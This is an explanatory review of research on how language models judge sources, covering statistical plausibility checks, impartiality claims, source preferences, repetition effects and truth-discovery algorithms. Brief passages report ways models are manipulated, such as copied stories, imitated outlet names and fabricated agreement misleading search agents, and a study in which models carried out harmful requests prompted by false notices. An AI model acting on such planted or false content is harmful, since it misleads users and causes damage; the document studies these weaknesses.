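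Pradhan and Goley suggest that these habits come from the training text. Good published work usually describes its methods in a certain way, so this style is a useful sign of quality. Published statistics are nearly always consistent, so learning to check them would help a model little in training. This fits the idea that training finds the right weight for a sign only if the sign varies in the training text. Training after pretraining didn't fix the problem. Over four stages of it, the gap in OLMo's reliance grew from 0.44 to 0.61 for suitable versus unsuitable methods, but only from 0.02 to 0.06 for valid versus impossible statistics.

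### A disclosed conflict of interest

The same experiment includes the closest thing so far to a test of self-description. In some versions of the chat, a source's message ended with a line revealing a conflict of interest. These lines changed the reliance index by only 0.018 on average, and by 0.056 when the analyst was alone. Mentioning the senior colleague's position made no difference.

The lines were oblique, so this doesn't necessarily mean that models ignore what sources reveal about themselves. In the investment scenario, the analyst adds "Same model I built when I sourced them", and the reader has to infer that the analyst has a personal stake in the company. A line in the health scenario is about the analyst's model predicting a surge two weeks before the state's system caught it, which sounds more like a recommendation than a conflict of interest. A plain admission such as "I own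 shares in this company", or a plain claim to have no stake, might have had a larger effect.

### Warnings in the prompt

If models can spot bad statistics but don't look for them, an instruction to look might help. Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions. The first, to evaluate all sources critically, had no meaningful effect. The second, to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, lowered reliance on the analyst in every model, by an average of 0.14 when the statistics were impossible and 0.10 when they were valid. The third was a checklist that named the kinds of error in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample size. The table shows the reliance index with and without the checklist.

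| Model | Impossible statistics, no warning | Valid statistics, no warning | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

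Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings produce "blanket skepticism rather than selective discernment". That describes the second instruction fairly but seems too harsh on the checklist. With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. But trust in valid statistics also fell considerably in Opus and Sonnet, and trust in impossible ones rose in Qwen and OLMo. As the researchers say, the checklist is also unrealistic, because its writer has to know in advance what kind of error to expect.

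Instructions can work much better when the model only has to disregard something. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) told a model that reads images and text to weigh only an article's evidence and ignore which outlet published it. This instruction removed 89% of the outlet's influence and made the model more sensitive to the evidence. A model can see an impartiality claim, like an outlet's name, without calculating anything, so an instruction to ignore such claims might succeed where an instruction to check statistics mostly fails. But an instruction to distrust sites that make these claims could cause the same broad loss of trust as the second warning.

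### What gets a page into an answer

AI search engines cite the pages they use in their answers, so publishers want to know what gets a page cited. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, seem to contradict the earlier finding on tone. They simulated three search engines with small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which answered questions from five web pages. For each question, they showed Google's Gemini the pages that the answer had used most and least, told it which was which, and asked it to explain the difference. Gemini then condensed the explanations into rules. On research questions, the rules for all three engines included using a neutral, objective tone.

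This is weak evidence that tone caused a page to win. A model given the winner can usually produce some reason to praise it, and neutral pages may also be longer or better organized. Still, the researchers' instructions suggested factors such as directness and structure but not tone, so Gemini apparently produced the rule about tone without being prompted to. That rule did not appear when the researchers repeated the process with the Google engine on a second set of questions, though a rule about giving a balanced and objective view of debatable topics remained.

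Wu and colleagues also rewrote pages to follow the rules. For research questions on the Google engine, this raised a page's average share of the answer from 20%, an equal share among five pages, to 44%. They report that each rule helped on its own. But asking only for more fluent text raised the share to 28%, so some of the gain from a rule about tone may come from having a model rewrite the page at all. Adding citations raised the share only to 21%, which fits the earlier result that references hardly matter.

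The two studies of tone measured different things, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Wan and colleagues recorded which of two opposing answers the model gave. Wu and colleagues recorded how much of the answer cited a page and how early, and their pages didn't need to disagree. An engine could quote a calm, well-organized page at length and still give another page's answer. A neutral tone may therefore help a page get used without making a model more likely to adopt its answer.

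### Page features and real citations

Studies of commercial search engines suggest that features of a page matter less than whether it fits the question. Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, analyzed about 2 million citations by four engines. Both work at a company that tracks such citations for software firms. Pages whose word overlap with the questions was one standard deviation higher had about 30% more citations. Most of the apparent benefit of popular recommendations, such as adding a section of frequently asked questions, disappeared when the researchers compared pages within the same website, because sites that follow this advice tend to get more citations anyway.

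The website a page belonged to alone explained 32% of the variation in citations. Adding every page feature raised this to 45% according to the paper's text, or 39% according to one of its tables, a gain of 13 or 7 percentage points.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, examined the search step that precedes citation. They collected 90 days of answers to commercial questions, mostly about home internet in the United States, then sent the questions again in a way that revealed which pages ChatGPT's search returned. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Every page it cited came from its own search results. How often and how high a page appeared in those results explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same site, while 14 page features together explained 2.8%.

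Again, the features that mattered were those that measured how well a page matched the question. Pages with a paragraph that matched a question better by one standard deviation had 15.5% more citations than other pages on the same site. Across all sites, pages that named an author, which gives readers something to check, had 14.9% more citations than pages that didn't, but there was no significant difference between pages on the same site.

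Neither study reports a result for tone or impartiality claims, and comparing pages within a site is a poor way to measure their effect. If a site puts "independent and unbiased" at the foot of every page, there are no pages without the claim to compare. Comparing different sites is also unreliable, since sites that make the claim may differ in many other ways. To get a clear answer, a publisher would have to add the claim to a random half of its pages.

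Such an experiment could find an effect unrelated to trust. When people ask for "unbiased reviews" of a product, a page that calls itself unbiased matches the request better than one that doesn't, so the search may return it more often. The claim would then affect which pages the model receives, before the model evaluates any of them.

### A direct test of the claim

A sentence about a source may change a model's answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models follow false claims more often when the source appears more credible. One experiment varied only a sentence stating how often the source had been right before. In another, a user's report that a lookup tool had returned an answer shifted most models' answers nearly as much as the tool's own output did. Models may thus take a description of where a claim came from largely at face value. But a track record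 is much more informative than the word "unbiased", and in these experiments the source didn't supply its own track record.

A direct test would show a model the same article in four versions that differ by at most one sentence. Each added sentence below has 12 words, and the results are invented to show how to read real ones.

| Version | Added sentence | Reliance, true figure | Reliance, false figure |
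|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | None | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated sentence | "We publish new articles every weekday morning and a newsletter on Sundays." | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Boilerplate | "We publish independent news and information without political bias of any kind." | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Checkable commitment | "The Alder Foundation provides all our funding and publishes its accounts annually." | 0.67 | 0.47 |

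The articles should be about fictional places so that the model can't answer from memory, but the model must still be able to recognize a false figure. An article could report a council's spending in four districts and give a total that either matches their sum or doesn't. A second page, with no description of its publisher, would give the other total without the breakdown. The model would then state the council's total spending, and the researchers would use Pradhan and Goley's index to calculate how much the model relied on the first page.

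The effect of the boilerplate is its result minus that of the unrelated sentence, because any extra sentence might change the answer slightly. Here the boilerplate raises reliance by 0.06 whether the figure is true or false, so the model doesn't get better at spotting errors. The commitment raises reliance by 0.06 for true figures and 0.01 for false ones, which would be an improvement. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) also recommends measuring responses to both true and false claims, because a model that rejects more false claims may only have stopped using its sources.

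Researchers should measure the model's answers rather than its rating of the page. Wan and colleagues found little connection between how credible a model rated a passage and how often its answer agreed with that passage. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), four open models carried out 93–99% of harmful requests based on false notices, and their ratings of the notices didn't predict which requests they would carry out. Asking for the rating first also made most of the models tested more cautious, so researchers who want ratings too should collect them in a separate conversation.

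The order of the two pages should be random. When Chen and Koudas shuffled eight sources, the model behind ChatGPT cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, although Gemini showed no such effect. The test should also use several wordings of each sentence, because a result for one slogan may not hold for another. A fifth version could state the source's past accuracy. If that had no effect either, the model might not be using any sentences about the source, so finding no effect from the boilerplate would mean little.

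The test would need many articles, because the effect may be as small as that of the conflict-of-interest lines. If the difference between two versions of an article has a standard deviation of 0.3, then:

articles needed = (2.8 × 0.3 ÷ effect)²

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an effect of 0.05 would require about 280 articles, and an effect of 0.02 about 1,760. Detecting an equally large change in the gap between true and false figures would require roughly twice as many.

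The result would show how much weight models give the claim, but not how much it deserves.

For the checkable commitment, the researchers could repeat the test with a search tool that returns the Alder Foundation's accounts. The accounts would confirm the stated funding for half of the articles and contradict it for the rest. A model that gives weight only to claims it can check should change its answer after reading the accounts, but hardly change it after reading the sentence.

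## Whether models use what they know about a source

A model that ignores a publisher's description of itself needs better evidence of the publisher's reliability. It often has this evidence for well-known outlets, because its training text contains many other people's opinions of them. A model may therefore have learned that Reuters is more reliable than a site run by a public relations firm, but its answers may not reflect this.

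### Learn2Discern

Ashkinaze and colleagues built a benchmark called Learn2Discern to measure whether models use what they know about a source. They chose 132 news sites, 22 for each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability, so a model couldn't do well just by favoring popular ones. They measured reliability with Lin and colleagues' combined expert rating. The 4,248 questions all had numerical answers. Some were ordinary trivia, and others were about obscure statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973.

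In each trial, a model revised its answer after seeing a site's figure, which was the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. Africa has 54 countries, for example, so a site might give the number as 18 or 162. The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models.

Source discernment is a rank correlation that equals 1 if a model always moves further for a more reliable site and 0 if reliability makes no difference. Scores ranged from 0.019 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to 0.06 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

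These scores look worse than they are, because the questions have very different scales. A model might move by 2 on a percentage and by thousands on an economic statistic, regardless of the site, so even an ideal model would score well below 1. A second measure avoids this by comparing trials with the same question and multiplier but different sites. On this measure, the models moved further for the more reliable site 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ties count as half, which also pulls the figure towards 50%, and in about 48% of trials the model didn't move at all. But if half of the pairs were ties, a score of 52% would still mean that the model moved further for the more reliable site in only 54% of the rest.

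Popularity influenced the models about twice as much as reliability did, though both correlations were very small (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learned to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness. On the real web, popular sites may well be more reliable on average, so the shortcut could help a little, but it would also count against a careful local newspaper that few people read.

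Newer models were better at judging the figures themselves. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 53% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-5's source discernment was only 0.032, lower than the older GPT-4o's. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, the newest model tested, so these results may not hold for current models.

The models might reasonably have discounted each site's figure because they got it secondhand, from a user. To test this, the researchers told two of the smaller models that they had searched the web and verified the figure, or showed them the figure as a search result. Neither change significantly affected source discernment.

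### Misjudging a site and not using the judgment

A model can fail this test because it misjudges how reliable a site is, or because it judges correctly but doesn't use that judgment. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate a site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and told them to shift their answers further for more reliable sites.

| Comparison | Correlation |
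|---|---|
| Change in answer and expert rating, without rating the site first | 0.03 |
| Change in answer and expert rating, after rating the site | 0.09 |
| Model's rating and expert rating | 0.41 |
| Change in answer and model's own rating | 0.46 |

The models knew moderately well which sites were reliable, but their own ratings only partly determined how far they moved, even though they were instructed to use those ratings. If their ratings had matched the experts' perfectly but they had used them no better, source discernment would have been about 0.46. If they had followed their own ratings perfectly, it would have been about 0.41. Fixing either problem alone would therefore improve discernment a great deal but still leave a large gap.

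Asking models for a rating first roughly tripled source discernment, but it remained very low. The instruction also included directions for using the rating, so the experiment can't show which part helped.

The second failure isn't inevitable. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's test, Qwen3.8-27B showed it but GPT-6 Sol didn't.

### How well models rate websites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models from 2024 the homepage text of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models matched NewsGuard's rating for 85–97% of the sites it rates as unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rates as reliable, and GPT-4o mini called 33% of those unreliable. A "reliable" rating from GPT-4o mini therefore had a likelihood ratio of at least 0.67 ÷ 0.15, or about 4.5, which is much stronger evidence than an impartiality claim is likely to be.

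All three models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets substantially more often than reliable outlets in the center or on the left. These rejections are mistakes only if NewsGuard's ratings are right, but a model that weighed sources by its own ratings would show the same tilt in its answers.

The models also listed keywords to explain their verdicts. For reliable sites, these included "neutral tone", "objectivity", "transparency" and "local news". If these were the real reasons, a network such as Metric Media would benefit. But the models may have reached their verdicts in some other way, such as by recognizing the outlets' names.

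In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested how well five small open models could judge a site's authority from its web address alone. They compared the models' scores for 10,000 domains with PageRank, a Google measure that is higher for pages with many links from well-linked pages. Qwen3-32B did best, with a correlation of 0.75. Showing the models text from the sites often made their judgments worse. For example, adding text lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation from 0.67 to 0.29 when it scored ten domains at once. The text did, however, help models separate domains with similar PageRanks. Yao and colleagues conclude that authority is different from writing style.

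PageRank measures a site's standing on the web, not its accuracy, so a model could do well on this test by knowing which sites are famous. In a smaller experiment to test whether such knowledge improves answers, the researchers wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs and collected ten web pages for each. The models answered from all ten pages, from the three they had scored as most relevant, or from the three whose addresses they had scored as most authoritative.

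| Model | All ten pages | Three most relevant | Three most authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 52% | 69% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 45% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 42% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 55% | 72% |

Guessing would get about half the answers right, so the models gained almost nothing from reading all ten pages. Keeping only the authoritative pages raised accuracy by 13 to 17 percentage points. With 120 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the exact gains are uncertain. The gains would probably also be smaller on ordinary questions, because Yao and colleagues chose subjects that attract misinformation and mixed pages from sites of high and low standing.

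This method gets around a model's failure to use its own ratings. The model scores the sites in a separate step and software discards the low-scoring pages, so they can't sway the model when it answers. An impartiality claim can't affect the scores, because the model sees only the site's address when scoring. But an honest new site would probably get a low score, and the software would discard its pages before the model read them.

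### Strong preferences among named sources

Other experiments have found that a source's name can matter a great deal. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but carried the names of different outlets, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models strongly preferred some outlets over others, and the models with strong preferences mostly agreed on how to rank them.

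The next experiment used real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to pick one of three articles. Swapping only the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would pick an article with a right-leaning view if it carried one of those outlets' names.

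Some of the preferences were sensible. When choosing between research papers, models picked the one labeled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health, but only 19% if they were about computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano favored the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its handle on the social network X. Khan and colleagues warn that a dishonest publisher could exploit this by imitating a trusted outlet's name.

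They also looked for the origin of the preferences in ten large collections of training text by counting how often each outlet's name occurred with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News occurred with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC occurred with it less and ranked high. This is mildly reassuring about impartiality claims, because it suggests that an outlet can't get a model to rank it highly just by appearing often beside a flattering phrase. But it is weak evidence, because a count can't distinguish praise from criticism.

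Newer models have strong preferences too. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as they searched the web for products, accommodation and research papers. The study compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models preferred Walmart, for example. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service as Booking.com.

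The most striking result comes from pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other. The table shows how often the models chose the worse item when they chose exactly one of the two.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Chose the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

A shop may have advantages, such as easier returns, that the list of requirements leaves out, so some of the 68% may reflect sound judgment. But the name itself had an effect, because models chose the same item more often when Song and colleagues relabeled it with a preferred source.

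A model may come to prefer a source through training that rewards it for choosing the better of two items. When the better item came more often from one source during such training, the model learned to prefer that source, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned which tag to rely on. Balancing the sources reduced the preference. A model may also prefer a source because it fills in missing information with its preconceptions about that source. Supplying the missing details reduced the preference too.

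### How preferences can be strong and discernment weak

A source's name can determine which article a model picks but hardly affect how far the model revises a number, partly because a preference can be strong without being accurate. A model that always chose the more famous of two outlets would show a very strong preference in Khan and colleagues' test but almost no source discernment in Learn2Discern, where famous outlets were no more reliable than obscure ones.

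The outlet's name can also affect the model's choice more in some tasks than in others. If two stories have the same content, the name is almost the only thing left to choose by, so even a slight preference can decide the choice. In Learn2Discern, the model already has its own answer. If it has learned that Africa has 54 countries, it should reject a figure of 162 from any newspaper, however reliable. Trials like this don't measure how the model weighs sources, and they lower the average effect of the source.

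The questions also differ. A question about journalistic standards draws attention to the outlet, while Learn2Discern asked only for a number and presented one outlet at a time. A model may know that one outlet is better than another and still not take reliability into account when it sees only one of them. The improvement after models rated the site first fits this explanation.

All this is plausible but untested, because the studies used different models and different outlets. Researchers could test it by showing a model two of the Learn2Discern sites at once, each giving a different wrong figure, and recording which figure the model moved towards. If the model reliably favoured the better site in this version but not in the original, it would evidently know which site was better but use that knowledge only when it could compare the two.

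### When repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues invented both the facts and the sources so that the models would have no prior knowledge of them, then measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer. Eleven of the 13 open models preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and governments ranked first overall. All 13 models tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Popularity had a similar effect in Learn2Discern, but it was much less clear there.

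Repetition could reverse the models' order of preference among sources. In the basic version of the experiment, one table of facts came from a government agency and a conflicting one came from a social media user. The researchers then added support for the social media user's table in three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference, percentage points |
|---|---|
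| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 |

When two tables gave the social media version, every model switched to it, even if both tables came from the same person. When a single table named two people, the models stayed with the government's version. So the models were responding to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. A careful reader would do the opposite, since repeating a claim adds no evidence unless it comes from another witness.

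A network of websites could exploit this by publishing one story on several sites. But a search system shouldn't remove every repeat, because some repetition is legitimate, such as when several newspapers have each confirmed the same story.

Schuster and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. They also instructed the model to consider the credibility of the sources. When a government agency's table conflicted with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of the repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government, although the training had included only newspapers and private individuals as sources.

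The training makes a model's preferences among sources more consistent, but it doesn't make them right. A model that prefers government sources will still favor a government's claim when the government is lying, even if repetition no longer sways the model. Schuster and colleagues say that no single ranking of sources is right in every context.

### Track records in the prompt

A model can't have learned the reputation of a site that launched last month, but a search system could supply the site's accuracy record so far. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested whether models use such a record. The prompt listed 20 weekly forecasts of a river's level by each of two people in a fictional village, Oren and Teo, along with the results. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. Six models then rated statements from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The table shows how much higher they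 rated a statement when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

| Model | New river forecast | Cause of a village event | Cause, better forecaster says he measures the river | Cause, better forecaster credits a river spirit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 11.5 | −4.7 |
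| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 26.0 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | −2.2 | −13.1 |

All six models used the record to judge new forecasts. A standard rule for small samples shows roughly how much they should have used it:

estimated accuracy = (correct forecasts + 1) ÷ (all forecasts + 2)

This gives 19 ÷ 22, or 86%, for the better forecaster and 11 ÷ 22, or 50%, for the other. If a new forecast is otherwise as likely to be right as wrong, the difference should be about 36 points. Four models came within about 7 points of that, while GPT-5 and Llama gave the record too little weight. These results are much better than those in Learn2Discern, probably because the models were given the record and didn't have to recall it.

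But the models may have applied the record too broadly. The second column covers statements about hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens caused a recurring summer fever. Skill at forecasting a river is little evidence of knowledge about fevers, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the record as much weight here as they did for the river. Only Llama mostly confined it to forecasts. A model that treated websites this way might trust a local news network on election fraud because the network had been right about gas prices.

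When the statements gave spirits as the cause instead, the record made almost no difference, with gaps of 5.8 points or less. The models already rated those statements very unlikely, so an endorsement could have little effect.

The last two columns test self-description, because the prompt gave no evidence that the forecaster really used either method. Compared with giving no explanation, saying that he read a marked post in the water reduced the gap in four models, left it almost unchanged in Sonnet and increased it in Qwen. Crediting a river spirit gave a smaller gap than the marked post in all six. So when the forecaster's record was known, a respectable description didn't reliably help him, and a strange one hurt him. There were only eight events, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. A forecasting method is also more specific than a claim to be unbiased.

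### Instructions and written principles

General instructions to be fair don't seem to work. When Khan and colleagues told models not to favor any news source, it had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence them, which helped but usually didn't fully restore the original order of sources. More specific instructions have worked somewhat better. Asking models to rate a site first improved source discernment, and Song and colleagues weakened source preferences with a prompt that countered models' preconceptions.

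An instruction also has to specify what the model should do instead. Telling a model to ignore every outlet's name would remove the tilt that Khan and colleagues found, but also the information that made AuthorityBench's filter useful.

Khan and colleagues suggest that users may need a way to adjust or override a model's preferences. This is consistent with a general principle in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave and aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. Anthropic's comparable document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), covers its general-access models, and Anthropic notes that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. These documents describe what developers intend, so tests such as Learn2Discern are needed to find out how a model treats its sources in practice.

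Giving users control wouldn't necessarily make answers more accurate, since some users would choose slanted sources.

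## Estimating reliability without the source's word

A search system can estimate a site's reliability from links from other sites, or from how well the site's statements agree with other evidence. Neither method has to rely on the site's description of itself or on what a language model remembers about it. Experts have rated only a small part of the web, but their ratings can give both methods a starting point.

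### Links from other sites

The simplest link-based measure is PageRank, which Yao and colleagues used as their standard of authority. They acknowledge that its scores lag for new sources and can undervalue a respected academic blog in a small field.

Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, combined links with existing ratings. From 103 million news articles, they mapped the links between 17,057 English-language news sites. They gave each site rated as reliable a label of 1, each site rated as unreliable −1 and each unrated site 0. One of their two best methods then repeats this calculation until the scores settle:

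score = label + discount × sum over linking sites of (share of that site's links that lead here × that site's score)

Suppose the discount is 0.3. An unrated site receives 5% of the links from a site with a score of 1 and 20% of the links from a site with a score of −1. Its score is 0.3 × (0.05 − 0.20) = −0.045, which is below zero, so the method classifies the site as unreliable.

On the largest test set, this method classified 82% of sites correctly. Calling every site reliable would have scored 77%. A version that used a site's outgoing links instead of its incoming ones scored only 70%. It makes sense that outgoing links are the weaker sign, since a publisher chooses them as freely as the words on its "About" page.

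Burdisso and colleagues' reliability scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with NewsGuard's ratings of 85 sites, but their method started with reliability labels for those same sites. When they removed the labels, the correlation fell to 0.67, compared with 0.54 for PageRank. The 0.67 figure is the relevant one for a site that nobody has rated.

Links also don't show why one site refers to another. If a newspaper links to a front group to expose it, the link raises the front group's score. A new site that nobody links to gets a score of 0, which Burdisso and colleagues suggest treating as "unknown", although their classification rule counts 0 as unreliable. The method does protect against networks of unrated sites, which can't raise their scores just by linking to one another because every score ultimately comes from a rated site.

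### How much weight each answer deserves

The other approach compares what sites say. Suppose a system knows how accurate its sources are and wants to answer a yes-or-no question. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, and the sources make their mistakes independently, a source with accuracy *a* should get this weight:

weight = ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the system can add up evidence instead of multiplying it.

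| Sources that give the same answer | Total weight |
|---|---|
| One at 90% accuracy | 2.20 |
| Three at 60%, independent | 1.22 |
| Six at 60%, independent | 2.43 |
| Six at 60%, all copies of one answer | 0.41 |

If the 90% source says "yes" and three independent 60% sources say "no", the answer is still "yes", with a probability of 73%. If six independent 60% sources say "no", the probability of "yes" falls to 44% and the answer changes to "no". If those six copied one another, they count as one source, and "yes" is 86% likely. A 50% source gets no weight. A source that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its "yes" is evidence for "no".

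Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because independent sources that are wrong will often give different answers. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) accounts for this by multiplying *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) by the number of possible wrong answers, which it assumes are equally likely. With five wrong answers, the weight of a source that is right 60% of the time rises from 0.41 to 2.01.

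### Estimating accuracy and truth in turn

In practice, nobody knows the sources' accuracies in advance, and measuring them requires knowing which answers are right. Truth-discovery algorithms estimate both, repeatedly using each estimate to update the other. Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which five sources say where five computer scientists work, and only source A is right about all five.

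| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

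With only the first three sources, a simple version of the algorithm works like this:

1. Treat all the sources as equally accurate and choose the most common answer for each researcher. This settles everyone except Carey, for whom there is a three-way tie.
2. Compare each source with the four settled answers. A agrees with all four, B with three and C with two.
3. Vote again, giving more weight to the more accurate sources. UC Irvine now wins for Carey.
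4. Recalculate the accuracies, which are now five out of five for A, three for B and two for C. Repeat until nothing changes.

A real system works with probabilities, so it doesn't treat a source as perfect after five answers. When Dong and colleagues set the sources' accuracies at 97%, 60% and 40%, the probability for UC Irvine was about 90%.

Sources D and E ruin the vote because both copy from C. When all five sources are counted, C's wrong answers win for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy.

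### Detecting copies

Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, since any two good sources will have many correct answers in common. Suppose two sites are each 80% accurate and every question has 10 equally likely wrong answers. The table compares two independent sites with a pair in which one site copies 80% of its answers from the other.

| Result on one question | Independent sites | One copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
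|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 64% | 77% | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16% | 40 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7% | 0.2 |

Ten shared right answers multiply the odds of copying by only about 6, while two shared mistakes multiply them by about 1,600. On yes-or-no questions, each shared mistake multiplies the odds by only about 4, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

The algorithm re-estimates copying in every round, as it revises its estimate of which answers are wrong. It then counts only the part of each site's vote that is probably independent. If six sites certainly copy one another but each finds 20% of its answers independently, together they count as about 1.25 sources (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on).

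Dong and colleagues tested this on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 71% |
| Vote weighted by accuracy | 79% |
| Vote adjusted for copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, allowing for similar author lists | 89% |

Adjusting for copying helped more than weighting by accuracy. Being widely copied is evidently not a good sign of reliability, since a plain vote among the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right only 58% of the time.

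*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes fails to detect copying when the source is good, because there are few mistakes to share. This method can also miss indirect copying, or two sites that both copy a third.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that at least 19% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies were legitimate reprints of news agency stories or of articles shared within a media group. Comparing the wording identified 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that an AI model had reworded.

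Another test by Metales and colleagues worked much better on the reworded articles. It measures the share of names, dates and figures in a later report that are missing from an earlier one, on the theory that a reporter who gathers the news independently will usually add some. It classifies the later report as a copy if that share is below 40%. The test caught 81–91% of the AI rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the natural cases in which two outlets had worked from the same source, such as a press release, because journalists tend to add new details.

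A more direct method is to trace where the evidence came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs an AI judge to group sources by their "evidence root". Two newspapers that summarize the same interview share a root, but they have separate roots if each interviewed a witness itself.

Sites that agree on a false story without copying one another remain an unsolved problem. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which fabricated agreement among apparently separate pages misled some search agents often and others hardly at all.

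### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied truth discovery to much of the web. Sixteen Google programs had extracted 2.8 billion simple statements from web pages, such as that Barack Obama's nationality is American. The paper defines a site's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it states is correct, so stating few facts doesn't lower a site's score.

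The programs that read the websites made far more mistakes than the websites did. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality read these pages and produce 12 votes for each answer. A system that treated every vote as a correct reading of a page would attribute the programs' errors to the pages. Google's model therefore estimates how reliable each program is, whether a page really made a statement, whether the statement is true and how accurate the site is. By default, it starts with every site at 80% accuracy and updates all these estimates in turn.

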